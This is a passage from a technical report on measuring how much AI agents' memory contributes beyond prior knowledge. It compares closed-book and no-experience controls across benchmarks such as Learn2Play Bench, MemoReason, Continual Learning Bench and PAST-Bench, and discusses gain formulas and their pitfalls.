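These scores are far below the 70% to 75% that the best memory system reached, so prior knowledge can't explain most of its success. That conclusion is much weaker for gotchas, the questions about local traps. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 38% of them correctly with no history, while AgentRunbook-R answered 31% correctly with 100 trajectories to search. The two runs used different models and there are only 29 such questions, but general experience of awkward websites seems to help a lot.

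The filter also reflects what four particular models knew at one date. The three models with no part in it averaged 11.7%, while the four that took part, or whose earlier versions did, averaged 7.5%. A gap in this direction would be expected if the filter mainly removed what those four families knew, but seven models are too few to establish that. The filter also keeps questions that two of the four models can answer.

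*RECON* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long case files, applied a similar filter. Three models tried all 1,604 draft questions without the files, and the researchers removed the 190 that several models answered correctly. They then tested the same three models on the remaining 1,414 questions. They call the result a "downward-biased floor by construction" because the filter had removed questions that these models could answer without the files. The same caution applies to the GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scores above.

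Filters also become less effective with newer models. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MuSiQue, a 2021 question set that models were supposed to be unable to answer without the accompanying texts. Llama 3.3 70B, a later model, scores over 26% without them, measured by word overlap with the correct answers. The same may happen to LongMemEval-V2 as newer models learn more about its software, or if its published questions and recordings end up in training data.

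### A reluctant model looks like an ignorant one

The models in the control, like the benchmark's reader, had to reply UNKNOWN instead of guessing, so the control partly measures willingness to answer. GPT-5.2 correctly answered none of the questions about page contents or the effects of actions. A model that guessed on the benchmark's true-or-false and multiple-choice questions would usually get a few right, so GPT-5.2 probably declined most of them. Its score of 4.7% and Kimi K2.5's 14.1% may reflect caution as much as knowledge.

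The main reader's 1.3% without evidence also depends on its instructions. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* gives an idea of how much the set-up matters. It used another reader, gpt-oss-120b, on the questions that fixed rules can score. The prompt always contained four pages from the recordings, taken from episodes without the specific answers the researchers were tracking. Without the memory under test, the reader was right in 11.5% to 20.5% of cases, depending on how the researchers had chosen the questions. Some of those answers may have come from the four pages, but the researchers also allow that the model already knew them.

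This affects the main scores too. A reader that outputs UNKNOWN when its prompt is empty may be more likely to answer when the prompt contains several pages from the site. If it then answers correctly from its weights, the answer still raises the memory system's score.

The recycled wrong answers have the opposite effect. If they describe how the public software works, a model that knows this software well will tend to choose them and may score below random guessing. A low closed-book score can then come from knowledge of the public software that doesn't apply to this site. These wrong answers suit a test of whether an agent has learned how one company's site differs, but a low score doesn't show that the weights play no part.

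An evaluator could deal with some of this by running the control twice, once allowing UNKNOWN and once requiring a best guess, and by publishing how often each model declined to answer. LongMemEval-V2's published scores don't separate wrong answers from refusals.

### Facts too recent to know

Asking only about recent events is another way to avoid the filter problem. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) does this for agents that search the web, where the same confound arises. With all search tools switched off, models correctly answered up to 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, an older benchmark of hard search questions, in at least one of four attempts.

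The new benchmark has 335 questions, and each depends on a fact published in the 90 days before its construction. The researchers took these facts from six regularly updated sources, such as earthquake records and sports results, and left out widely reported events. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With tools, they scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both.

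These questions lose their advantage once a new model's training data covers the period. Tests of agent memory can avoid this problem, since an evaluator can always create a private site and record new episodes on it. But if the site is built with familiar software, the model can still use most of what it already knows about that software.

### Learn2Play Bench: games with invented rules

A designer can also write rules that exist nowhere else. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch gets the player promoted, while working hard does not. In Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king and must infer his tastes from what he accepts and refuses. In Haunted Inn, the player assigns rooms to guests and discovers taboos, such as not putting an actor next to a scholar. The agent reads a description of the situation,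 picks an action from a list and reads the result. The same actions always produce the same result, and a program scores every episode.

Familiar games are a weaker test because an improving score has two possible explanations. Some earlier studies of repeated attempts used Jericho, a collection of published text adventures. An agent that does better on its fifth attempt may have learned the map from the first four, or its early attempts may have helped it recall a walkthrough from its training data. Counterintuitive rules also make a better test than merely unfamiliar ones, because general knowledge misleads the agent. For example, in a game where hard work doesn't lead to promotion, an agent that relies on what it knows about real offices will keep working hard and won't be promoted.

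Ten of the games are fixed, so the same map or set of recipes returns in every episode. The other ten are re-shuffled, so the characters, objects or layout change while the rule stays the same. Agents play the five hardest games for ten episodes and the others for five. Li and colleagues run three trials of each game, each starting with no memory of the others. Each hard game counts three times in the averages, so the five hard games together have the same weight as the fifteen normal ones.

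They convert each raw score x to z = 100x / C, where C is a reference score for that game. For 14 games C is the proven best score. For another four it is an estimate, and three of those are hard games, so a third of the total weight depends on estimates. With y(t) as the average of z over the trials at episode t, and T as the number of episodes, they measure learning in two ways:

learning gain = average of the last k values of y − average of the first k values, where k = min(3, ⌊T/2⌋)

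learning slope = b in the straight line y = a + b·t that best fits all T values

Suppose an agent scores 20, 30, 50, 60 and 70 in five episodes. Here k is 2, so the gain is 65 − 25 = 40 points. The slope is 13 points per episode. Li and colleagues also report the average score over all episodes, and the best score in each trial, averaged over trials.

The table shows part of the results. The agents in every row except the one without memory ran in OpenCode, a coding-agent harness that gives the model a command line and files.

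| Player | Best episode | Average | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 | +5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 | +5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 | +5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 | +6.30 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory between episodes | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 | −1.08 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 | +7.33 |
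| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 | +4.62 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 | +2.72 |

The runs without memory are the most important control. Claude Opus 5 did not improve when it lost its history after each episode, and neither did Kimi K3 (+0.3) or GPT-5 Mini (−0.1). These runs used a simpler harness than OpenCode, so the 26-point difference in gain between the two Claude Opus 5 rows isn't due to memory alone. Within the simpler harness, Claude Opus 5 gained 0.7 to 12.3 points, depending on which of five methods it used to carry experience forward.

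Prior knowledge still helps, though. Without any memory, Claude Opus 5 averaged 36.6 out of 100, since it could react to feedback during an episode and some sensible moves work in any game. Its best-episode score averaged 53.4. Several tries and some luck can raise the best score even when an agent learns nothing between episodes, so a high best score is poor evidence of learning. The gain is better evidence because it subtracts the starting level, but it can make an agent that starts badly look better than it is. GPT-5 Mini gained 9.2 points in OpenCode but averaged only 22.3 there, compared with 30.5 in the simpler harness with no memory.

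Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest scores of any model in OpenCode, and Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most. The harness mattered about as much as a new generation of model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, the older Claude Opus 5 had a best score of 81.8 and a gain of 27.1, both higher than Claude Opus 5.5's in OpenCode.

### What the comparison with people shows

Li and colleagues conclude that the top human players outperform the best agent, but this holds only for best scores and only for a selected group. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, and the researchers picked the top records afterwards. The "best student" is therefore a different person from game to game, and the selection favours lucky runs. The average student's best episode scored 43.6, far below any of the four models in the table with memory. Even the best students had a lower average score than Claude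 Opus 5.5.

The conditions were also unequal because the students could not use AI tools or write code, while agents in OpenCode could. In Model Auditor, where players predict the output of a hidden machine, Claude Opus 5 wrote programs to fit the machine's rules and scored 100 in two episodes. Two of the best human players tested the machine less and less in later episodes. Li and colleagues suggest the effort may have discouraged them.

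### Learning the rule or learning the answer

An agent can improve at a fixed game by saving a sequence of moves, as the agent in an earlier section saved a friend's payment account. To find out how much of the learning came from saving moves, Li and colleagues made a version of the re-shuffled games that repeated the same instance for ten episodes. They compared seven models in OpenCode, not including Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

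When the instance repeated, Claude Sonnet 5 had the steepest learning slope of the seven models, 4.90 points per episode. When the instance changed, its slope fell to 2.23, the second lowest. Claude Opus 5's slope fell only from 4.10 to 3.51, and Qwen 3.8 Max's rose from 3.16 to 3.57, although its comparison covers nine games instead of ten. A benchmark with only repeated tasks would have ranked Claude Sonnet 5 as the best learner.

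The records of Poisoner illustrate the difference. In one trial, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its five episodes. In its notes it recommended always choosing the same position, although the king had refused some of those dishes. Claude Opus 5 worked out a condition with five food features and repeatedly scored 100 on new menus.

An agent can learn a game's rules and still score poorly because it plans badly. In Haunted Inn, Claude Opus 5 wrote down the taboos correctly but filled the rooms one guest at a time, until the last guest had nowhere safe to stay. Li and colleagues labeled whether agents had discovered the rules in each game, but they didn't combine the labels into an overall figure because the criteria mixed discovering a rule with playing well.

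The games will also become less reliable over time. The templates can generate new layouts, characters and parameters for the hidden rules, but a model trained on the published descriptions could already have learned that stealing lunches is rewarded. Most workplaces also differ from these games. An office site follows ordinary conventions with a few exceptions, so a good agent should use its prior knowledge and learn the exceptions. A test that makes prior knowledge useless can't measure how well an agent combines it with experience.

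### MemoReason: the same text with other names

A third remedy is to keep realistic material but change the names in it. Continual Learning Bench, a June 2026 benchmark, similarly obfuscates its databases. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) goes further, pairing every real text with fictitious versions to measure how much familiarity helps.

They started with the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and 12 questions about each. They then replaced the people, places, companies, dates and numbers with invented ones, making ten fictitious versions of each text. This gave 1,200 factual questions and 12,000 fictitious ones.

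The replacements follow rules that keep each text coherent. If a text reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events stay in the same order, and people's ages stay plausible. An AI agent drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people checked them, which took about 200 hours. They corrected almost half of the questions and answers.

Some questions ask for a fact stated in the text, and others need arithmetic, reasoning about dates or other inference. The answers also differ in how they respond to the new names. Some change with the names, some stay the same, and in some cases the right response is that the text doesn't contain the answer. For each question, the measure is

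Δ = average accuracy on the ten fictitious versions − accuracy on the factual version

The model has the full text both times, and the reasoning steps are identical. A negative Δ therefore suggests that familiar content helps the model reason.

Tighidet and colleagues tested nine models. All nine did significantly worse on the fictitious texts, by 6.5 to 8.1 points, on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names. The largest drop in any category was 15.7 points, for a small model on inference questions. Where the answer stayed the same, only three models declined significantly. Over all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, which made its error rate 1.78 times as high (7.70%, up from 4.33%).

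Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions about fictitious texts matched the real-world fact. An evaluator therefore can't rule out the influence of the weights by checking whether wrong answers look memorised.

The gap between a model's accuracy on factual and fictitious texts can also be misleading on its own. Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.37 points on the fictitious texts, less than half as much as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it got 78% of the factual questions right and 77% of the fictitious ones. Tighidet and colleagues therefore rank models by their accuracy on the fictitious texts and report the gap beside it.

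Their experiment with partly changed texts may matter most for office agents. For the models they show, accuracy fell as they replaced up to about half of the names and numbers, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. In a half-changed text, familiar names appear next to facts that contradict what the model knows about them. A customised ServiceNow site is similar, with mostly familiar pages and a few that work differently, so it may be harder for an agent than a completely invented site.

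### Familiarity also helps an agent search

MemoReason supplies the text directly, so it doesn't show how prior knowledge affects finding information. Gu and colleagues' SynthWorlds does, using two collections of 6,290 linked pages each, with the same facts and structure. One collection uses real names, such as Geoffrey Hinton, and the other replaces them with invented ones, such as Caleb Ardent. Models answer questions that combine facts from several pages, and agents try to get from one page to another by clicking links.

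Without documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 on the questions with real names and close to 0 on the renamed ones, so the renaming worked as intended. In the navigation task, agents that saw only the links succeeded 20 to 30 points more often in the real-name version, evidently because they guessed where links would lead. In 48% of its steps, GPT-5-mini mentioned something it had not yet seen on any page. Letting the agents read the full pages narrowed the gap by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but did not close it.

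Search did not always narrow the gap between the real-name and invented-name versions. When models ran one search before answering, scores rose in both versions, but more with real names, so the gap widened by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini. When they alternated between searching and reasoning, the gap was 5.2 points smaller than without documents for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 points smaller for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues trace most of the remaining gap on these questions to retrieval, which found fewer of the right pages in the invented world. A closed-book score of zero therefore doesn't rule out help from prior knowledge, because a model that can't answer a question from its weights may still know enough to search well for the answer.

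The two studies got different results once the search was over. Gu and colleagues gave the models all the necessary pages along with some irrelevant ones, and the models did as well or better with invented names. Tighidet and colleagues still found a drop in performance. This may be because their texts also had new numbers and dates and many of their questions required calculation, but neither study tested this.

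Renaming also leaves general knowledge in place. An invented university won't appear in a model's training data, but the model can still use the fact that universities have students. If an evaluator renamed every menu on a ServiceNow site, an agent could still use its knowledge of filters, forms and approval steps. To remove that advantage, the evaluator would have to change how the site works, as the games do.

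### Why subtraction can misstate what memory contributes

Subtracting the closed-book score from the score with memory can mislead as a way to account for prior knowledge. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions about a company's site and, unrealistically, knows why the model gave each answer.

| Questions | Without memory | With memory | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Right | Right | The model knew the answer, and the records also contained it |
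| 5 | Right | Wrong | An outdated record misled the model |
| 30 | Wrong | Right | Only the records contained the answer |
| 15 | UNKNOWN | Right | The model knew the answer but gave it only after seeing pages from the site |
| 35 | Wrong | Wrong | The model didn't know, and the system didn't find the answer |

The memory's apparent gain of 40 points, from 20 closed-book to 60 with memory, doesn't match any row or sensible combination of rows. The records supplied 30 answers that the model didn't have and did harm in 5 cases. They contained the answers to 45 questions, which is the relevant figure if the company later switches to a model that knows less.

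A better control gives the model unrelated records of the same length from the same site. If seeing any pages from the site is enough to stop the model from declining questions it can answer, it will answer the 20 questions from the closed-book run plus the 15 it had declined, for a total of 35. That is 25 fewer than 60, which matches the 30 answers the relevant records supplied minus the 5 they spoiled.

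Real data contain all of these effects. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* tested the same reader with and without one recorded page. When the page contained the answer, it corrected 40.7% of the reader's wrong answers. When the researchers paired questions with pages at random, the page still corrected 11.8% of the wrong answers and spoiled 14.5% of the right ones. Some of the random pages happened to contain the answer, so the mere presence of a page doesn't explain all of those corrections. The study had no condition with irrelevant text of equal length, and the paper states that it can't isolate the effect completely.

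*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) swapped the contents of the memory. Its agents save notes in files during a long task, and the harness replaces the context when it is full. The researchers copied each run at that point and continued it with the notes intact, with blank notes, or with notes of similar length from another task in the same environment. Blank notes reduced the average success rate by 14.1 points, and the wrong notes reduced it by 11.5. The second drop shows that the content of the notes mattered, not just their presence, though it combines the loss of useful notes with any harm from misleading ones. The notes came from within one episode, but the method would work equally well between episodes.

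*LiveBrowseComp* describes a test in which researchers removed every document that supported the right answer from the collection that models could search. The models averaged 26.1% without search and 6.2% with it. The two scores would have been about equal if closed-book knowledge and search simply added up. The fruitless searches apparently led the models away from answers they would otherwise have given, so an evaluator can't assume that a model keeps its closed-book answers when it starts to use a memory.

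The difference between scores with and without memory also depends on which model receives the memory. *REM* (2026) gave the same stored experience to five coding models that solved between 20% and 53% of their tasks without it. The three weaker models gained 1.0 to 4.1 points, and the two strongest lost 2.0 to 9.1. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. Most of these figures come from one run per model, so they are uncertain, but a memory that helps one model may distract another that would have found the bug itself.

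### Experience written into the weights

Closed-book controls assume that a model with an empty prompt has only its original training to draw on. But some memory systems write experience into the weights, which Luo and colleagues call parameter internalization. One method they describe removes retrieved passages during training, so the model must learn to work without them.

In *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026), the agent stores its experience in weights as it works. When its context fills up, it turns the session into questions and answers and briefly trains a small set of additional weights on them. Those weights then influence its later decisions without the text having to return to the prompt. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (Suri and Manocha, 2026) skips this training step. A second network reads the model's internal activations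 from past sessions and computes the additional weights directly, while a separate buffer keeps exact details as text. On two benchmarks of chat memory, this system scored 1 to 45 points higher than text-based memory systems with three small models.

An agent that stores episodes in its weights could answer a question about last week's episode with no memory in its prompt. An evaluator running the usual control would record the answer as parametric knowledge and wrongly conclude that memory had contributed nothing. The right comparison is with the weights from before the episode. The evaluator can detach the additional weights if the system keeps them separate, but needs a saved copy of the old model if the system trains the main weights. The condition of origin from earlier in this report should likewise exclude only information that was in the weights before the episode began.

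Even in this comparison, the agent might do better because training on any recordings of web tasks makes a model better at using websites. To show that the agent remembers particular episodes, an evaluator could train a second copy on an equal number of episodes from a different site and compare the two.

*Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026) makes the closed-book control part of the memory system. The system labels a fact as worth storing if the model answers correctly only with the memory, and as not worth storing if the model answers correctly alone. A lucky guess could therefore keep a useful fact out of the store. The system also periodically trains the model on what it has stored, so the model depends less on the store over time. Subtracting the closed-book score from the score with memory would then make memory's contribution appear to shrink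 even as the agent remembered more.

*Route to Remember* (2026) trains a user's history into a model's weights. It found that this works well for recent material, but the model forgets facts as they age and can't tell when a fact was never recorded. A text store does better in both cases. The proposed design has the model answer from its weights first and then checks the answer against the text. The same fact may then be in both the weights and the text, so removing either one alone could leave the score almost unchanged. An evaluator has to remove both to measure how much the experience contributed.

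## Comparing runs with and without earlier experience

An agent's score on a task combines what it could already do with what it learned from earlier episodes. To separate the two, an evaluator can run the same system on the same task twice, once with access to those episodes and once without. On a ServiceNow site, for example, an agent might handle ten requests in a row, keeping its memory throughout. In a second run, the harness erases the memory after every request, so the agent handles the tenth as if it were new to the site. If both runs use the same model, instructions, tools and limits, the difference between their scores on the tenth request estimates what the first nine contributed.

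The run without earlier experience estimates what would have happened if the agent had had no past. It serves the same purpose as a closed-book control for a question-answering model. The agent can still explore and correct itself within the current episode, so this run removes only what it would have carried over from earlier ones.

Comparing late episodes with early ones, as Li and colleagues do to calculate learning gain in Learn2Play Bench, mixes the effect of experience with differences in task difficulty. Suppose an agent scores 0.60 on its first request and 0.50 on its tenth, which is much harder. If the same agent scores 0.20 on the tenth request without memory, its experience raised its score there by 0.30, even though it scored lower than on the first request. Conversely, an agent that learns nothing will still score higher over time if the later tasks are easier.

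### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) applied this comparison to six domains in *Continual Learning Bench*. In each domain, an agent works through a fixed schedule of related problems.

| Domain | Problems | What an agent could learn | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 19 bug fixes in two Python projects | Where the code is and which tests work | Share of the step limit saved |
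| Radio monitoring | 90 scans of one frequency band | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | Overlap of reported and true occupied frequencies |
| Epidemiology | 20 datasets from five studies of an invented disease | How patients' traits affect survival | Improvement on a single average estimate |
| Databases | 40 questions about product reviews | How the tables are organised | Share of the query limit saved |
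| Poker | 120 hands against three kinds of opponent | Each opponent's fixed habits | Average profit per hand |
| Sales forecasting | 12 yearly forecasts for a furniture retailer | Stable growth rates and price effects | One minus the relative error |

Asawa and colleagues admit a task only if it meets three criteria. A system must start well below the best possible score because its training didn't cover what there is to learn. The problems must share some hidden structure, such as one codebase's layout or one opponent's habits. And the environment must let the system learn this structure, for instance through error messages, so that early problems help with later ones. Two authors and two or three specialists in the field then review each task.

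Asawa and colleagues argue that these criteria rule out chaining together problems from existing benchmarks, which are usually unrelated to one another. For the software domain, they still took the 19 bug fixes from SWE-bench, an existing benchmark, but chose fixes from the same project and period so that the lessons would overlap. Both projects are public, however, and a model may know them from training. Without any earlier experience, systems scored between 0.31 and 0.53 out of 1 in this domain, so it probably meets the headroom criterion less well than the others.

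In the database domain, for example, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products in three categories, using a database it has never seen. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 − q/15, where q is the number of queries used, and a wrong answer scores zero.

Asawa and colleagues deliberately made the database awkward to use. They shortened column names, changing "price" to "prc" and naming the column for verified purchases "vrf". Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for the other products. The electronics data has no table of product attributes, and the musical instruments data has no table of categories. One column contains an outdated average rating for only some of the office products, which can mislead an agent that doesn't look closely.

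One question is how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent that already knows which table holds electronics reviews and what "vrf" means needs one query and earns 0.93. An agent without that knowledge might need three queries and earn 0.80. The difference is small on a single easy question, but much larger when the agent without experience runs out of queries or misreads the data and earns nothing.

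After question 20, a migration changes the database. Electronics gets a second price column with current prices, and the old column stays. The review dates for musical instruments move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the original dates disappear. The attributes table for musical instruments gets the suffix "_legacy", and a new table replaces it. An agent that keeps using the old price column will get a plausible number and no error message. The second half tests whether the agent notices that part of its experience is out of date.

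### Gain and normalised gain

For each problem t, the gain is the reward with experience minus the reward without it:

gₜ = rₜ(with) − rₜ(without)

The subtraction removes whatever makes a problem easy or hard for that system in both runs. Rewards in different domains use different scales, however. A gain of 0.2 is large for a forecast scored out of 1 and small for poker, where an expert who knows each opponent's strategy would win about 9.5 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). Asawa and colleagues therefore divide the average gain by the headroom, the distance between the score without experience and the maximum:

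normalised gain = (average with − average without) / (maximum − average without)

Suppose a system averages 0.30 without experience and 0.45 with it, and the maximum is 0.90. The gain is 0.15 and the headroom is 0.60, so the normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25% of the possible improvement. Another system that goes from 0.60 to 0.75 also gains 0.15, but its normalised gain is 50% because its headroom is only 0.30.

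This ratio becomes unstable when the score without experience is near the maximum. Suppose a system scores 0.88 without experience and 0.89 with it. Its normalised gain is 0.01 / 0.02 = 50%, even though the improvement could easily be chance. If the run without experience had scored 0.87, the gain would be 67%, and at 0.89 it would be 0%. In the earlier example, moving the baseline of 0.30 by the same 0.01 changes the gain only from 25% to 24% or 26%.

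Losses near the maximum distort an average even more, because the ratio can't go above 100% but has no lower limit. A system that falls from 0.88 to 0.78 gets −500%, and averaging that with five domains at 25% each gives an overall score of about −63%. The headroom criterion exists partly to exclude such tasks.

### What the gains show

The table gives normalised gains for seven of the twelve systems that Asawa and colleagues tested. The domain figures come from applying the formula to their published totals, and they reproduce the published averages in the last column. With full history, the harness keeps the whole record of earlier problems in the prompt for as long as it fits. The notepad systems have the model keep its own notes, and ACE keeps a "playbook" of lessons that it revises after each problem.

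| System and model | Radio | Software | Epidemiology | Databases | Poker | Sales | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% | 23% | 7% | 25% | 3% | 71% | 25.4% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 6% | −13% | 44% | 7% | 65% | 23.9% |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20% | 27% | −3% | 36% | −2% | 42% | 20.2% |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 38% | 7% | −2% | 24% | −4% | 57% | 20.1% |
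| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 8% | 16% | 11% | −25% | 75% | 18.2% |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 0% | 18% | 13% | 7% | 0% | 13% | 8.6% |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 17% | 6% | −48% | 19% | 0% | 53% | 7.8% |

The best system used about a quarter of its headroom, and nearly half of that came from the sales domain. Without sales, its average would be about 16%. With the same model, GPT-5.4, full history gained more than twice as much as ACE and cost $18 per run, compared with $63 for ACE. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simple history beats dedicated memory systems. That holds for ACE and the GPT-5.4 notepad, but Mem0 gained as much as full history.

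The radio domain is the cleanest test of experience because differences in skill between the models did not affect the baseline. Without earlier scans, every system averaged 0.22 out of 1, since it could report only the transmitters active at that moment. GPT-5.4 with full history reached 0.51. ACE stayed at 0.22 over 90 scans, so its playbook evidently failed to preserve the list of transmitters.

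The ratio was unstable in the epidemiology domain. GPT-5.4 with a notepad scored 0.069 per dataset without its earlier notes and 0.024 with them. The maximum is 0.162, so the loss of 0.045 is divided by the remaining 0.093, which gives −48%. But GPT-5.4 inside ACE scored only 0.019 without experience. If the notepad system had also scored 0.019 without its notes, its result would have been about +3%, and its average over the six domains would have been 16% instead of 8%.

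The harnesses may explain some of the difference between those baselines, but chance could also explain much of it. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times with experience and only once without. In their tables of results by domain, each gain has the same margin of error as the corresponding reward, so the margins on the gains leave out uncertainty in the baseline.

The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, used the same benchmark but compared all systems that share a model with one baseline, which they describe as the average of five runs without experience. In the software domain with GPT-5.4, both papers give ACE a score of 0.609 and Mem0 a score of 0.584. Mem0 gained more than ACE when each was compared with its own baseline (0.157 versus 0.083), but less when both were compared with the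 shared baseline (0.086 versus 0.111).

A system's own baseline is suited to measuring how much experience adds to that system. A shared baseline is better for choosing a memory system for a given model, because it ranks the systems by their final scores. The two papers don't provide independent evidence about ACE and Mem0, since most of their GPT-5.4 scores for these systems agree to three decimal places.

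### PAST-Bench

Continual Learning Bench lets a system keep its entire history in the prompt. In PAST-Bench, Xue and colleagues clear the context after every episode, so any improvement must come from what the agent stored. The benchmark has 204 episodes across 26 scenarios. In one scenario, an early episode establishes that outside observers may appear in a meeting summary but must not receive the meeting note. The agent is later asked to send a planning note to the people who should have it, with no reminder of the rule. An agent that remembers the rule sends the note to two colleagues and leaves out the observer.

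Episodes have four roles. Cold episodes show how well the agent performs before it could have learned anything. In learning episodes, the agent encounters a fact, a procedure or a correction. Evaluation episodes, like the request to share the note, need that information but don't mention it. Control episodes test for other explanations of success, for instance by removing the earlier material or planting an outdated version.

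Xue and colleagues run each evaluation episode both with and without access to what earlier episodes stored. They don't use the cold episodes as the baseline because those contain different tasks. The gain is the score with experience minus the score without it, as their appendix states. Their main formula has a typo that subtracts the score without experience from itself, which would always give zero.

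The scenarios cover four capabilities. Memory means recalling a single fact, preference or rule. Procedural reuse means repeating a workflow of several steps. Update means using a corrected value, such as a new release date, instead of the old one. Information gathering means looking up stored material at the right moment.

Information gathering doesn't test retention, because the evaluators plant the material in the agent's store before the scenario begins. The material therefore fails the condition of origin. An agent that succeeds has consulted its records when it needed to, but it didn't have to decide what was worth saving or extract it from an episode.

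The table shows results for seven models in the same agent framework, Hermes. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the last five columns are gains.

| Model | Without | With | Memory | Procedures | Information | Update | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.75 | +0.37 | +0.19 | +0.07 | +0.34 | +0.24 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.71 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +0.11 | +0.36 | +0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.71 | +0.32 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.29 | +0.20 |
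| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.67 | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.28 | +0.19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.57 | 0.73 | +0.33 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.50 | 0.67 | +0.33 | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.18 | +0.17 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.53 | 0.66 | +0.26 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.12 | +0.13 |

All seven models gained from experience, by 0.13 to 0.24 overall. Most of the gain came from recalling facts and replacing outdated ones, while much less came from repeating procedures. Excluding the information-gathering scenarios raises the overall gains to between 0.14 and 0.30.

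Only the differences between the highest and lowest gains are large compared with the variation between runs. Over three runs with MiniMax-M2.7, the gain for Hermes averaged 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.04. With so few runs, the 95% margin of error is about 0.10 in either direction. Xue and colleagues' improved framework, Hermes+, gained 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and they say the extra 0.02 is smaller than the variation between runs. If other models vary about as much, these results are too noisy to rank reliably the five models with gains between 0.17 and 0.20.

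Xue and colleagues generated the tasks with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked them by hand. GPT-5.4 had the largest gain, but Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the middle, so there is no clear sign that writing the tasks gave a model an advantage.

### ReScopeBench and newer models

More recent models have gained far more from earlier experience on a benchmark designed to make it valuable. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 352 ReScopeBench tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as cinema booking. GPT-6 Astra averaged 25.9 out of 100 without earlier experience and 77.5 with it. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 21.9 to 75.0. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score with experience, 81.1.

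Some models still scored low with earlier experience. GPT-5.4 rose only from 0.1 to 15.0, and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 1 in both runs.

These gains depend partly on the rules of the benchmark. Each application limits how many resource-intensive operations an agent may perform. Huang and colleagues set the limits high enough for an agent to finish the task and correct outdated knowledge, but too low for it to search everything again. With looser limits, agents without memory would probably do better and the gains would shrink. A company could see a smaller benefit than the benchmark suggests if exploring its own site takes few resources.

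The two runs also become less alike as they proceed, because each application keeps its state from one task to the next and the two agents act differently. An agent with memory may complete a booking that the other fails to make, so by the tenth task they may face different sets of free seats. The gain on that task then reflects each agent's earlier changes to the application as well as what it remembered. Resetting the application before every task would avoid this, but would also remove the continuity that the benchmark aims to simulate.

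Huang and colleagues used unannounced changes to test whether the agents kept their records current. They selected 487 cases in which an agent had correctly recorded everything that was about to change. On average, the agents had recorded 21% of the new information after the first task affected by the change and 65% after the fourth. They still had about 90% of the information that remained valid.

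### Equal gains by different routes

Two agents can have the same overall gain but differ in which capabilities improve. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the model, the frameworks Hermes and nanobot both gained 0.13 on PAST-Bench. Hermes improved on all four capabilities, with half of its total improvement in memory. Nanobot gained 0.37 on updates and only 0.06 on memory, and lost 0.06 on procedures.

Xue and colleagues try to capture such differences with a mechanism-evidence score. For each scenario, they specify what a successful agent should save and how it should retrieve it, and then compare the recorded behaviour with that specification. The score is the average of five parts:

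M = (W + A + U + H + (1 − P)) / 5

W measures how well the material saved in learning episodes matches what the agent should have saved. A is the average correctness of the evaluation episodes, where an episode counts as zero if the agent didn't use the expected kind of retrieval. U combines correct answers with evidence that the agent changed its records after an update. H compares scores on evaluation episodes that are less similar to the original lesson with scores on more similar ones. P is the share of saved entries that are irrelevant.

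Hermes scored 0.64 and nanobot 0.57. Xue and colleagues explain that nanobot's gain came mostly from one capability, and that nanobot had no consistent record of saving information and then reading it. An agent that answers correctly by chance, or finds the answer somewhere unexpected, gets more credit in the gain than in the mechanism score.

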